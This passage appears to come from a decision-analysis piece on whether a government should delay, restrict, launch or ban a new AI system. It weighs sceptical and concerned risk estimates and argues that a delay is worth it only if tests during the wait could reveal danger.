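On the sceptics' estimate, waiting loses 5 units and can prevent an expected loss of at most 1.2, so it is never worthwhile. On the concerned group's estimate, a good chance of a warning changes the best choice from a permanent ban to a delay followed by a restricted launch. Better tests would therefore help people who want the benefits of AI as well as those who fear it.

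The results depend on Restrict reducing the payoff only slightly. If it reduced the payoff by 25 units, the risk were 5% and half of dangers would show up during the wait, the government should wait and then launch without Restrict. The results also depend on a cancelled launch staying cancelled and on rivals not going ahead anyway.

Before a government agrees to a delay, it should ask the delay's supporters which tests they will run, what result would make them cancel the launch, and how likely a dangerous system would be to produce that result. If they can't name any evidence that the delay would produce, d is probably close to zero. The delay is then justified only if it makes the system safer. Otherwise, the government should restrict the system now, launch it, or give it up for good.
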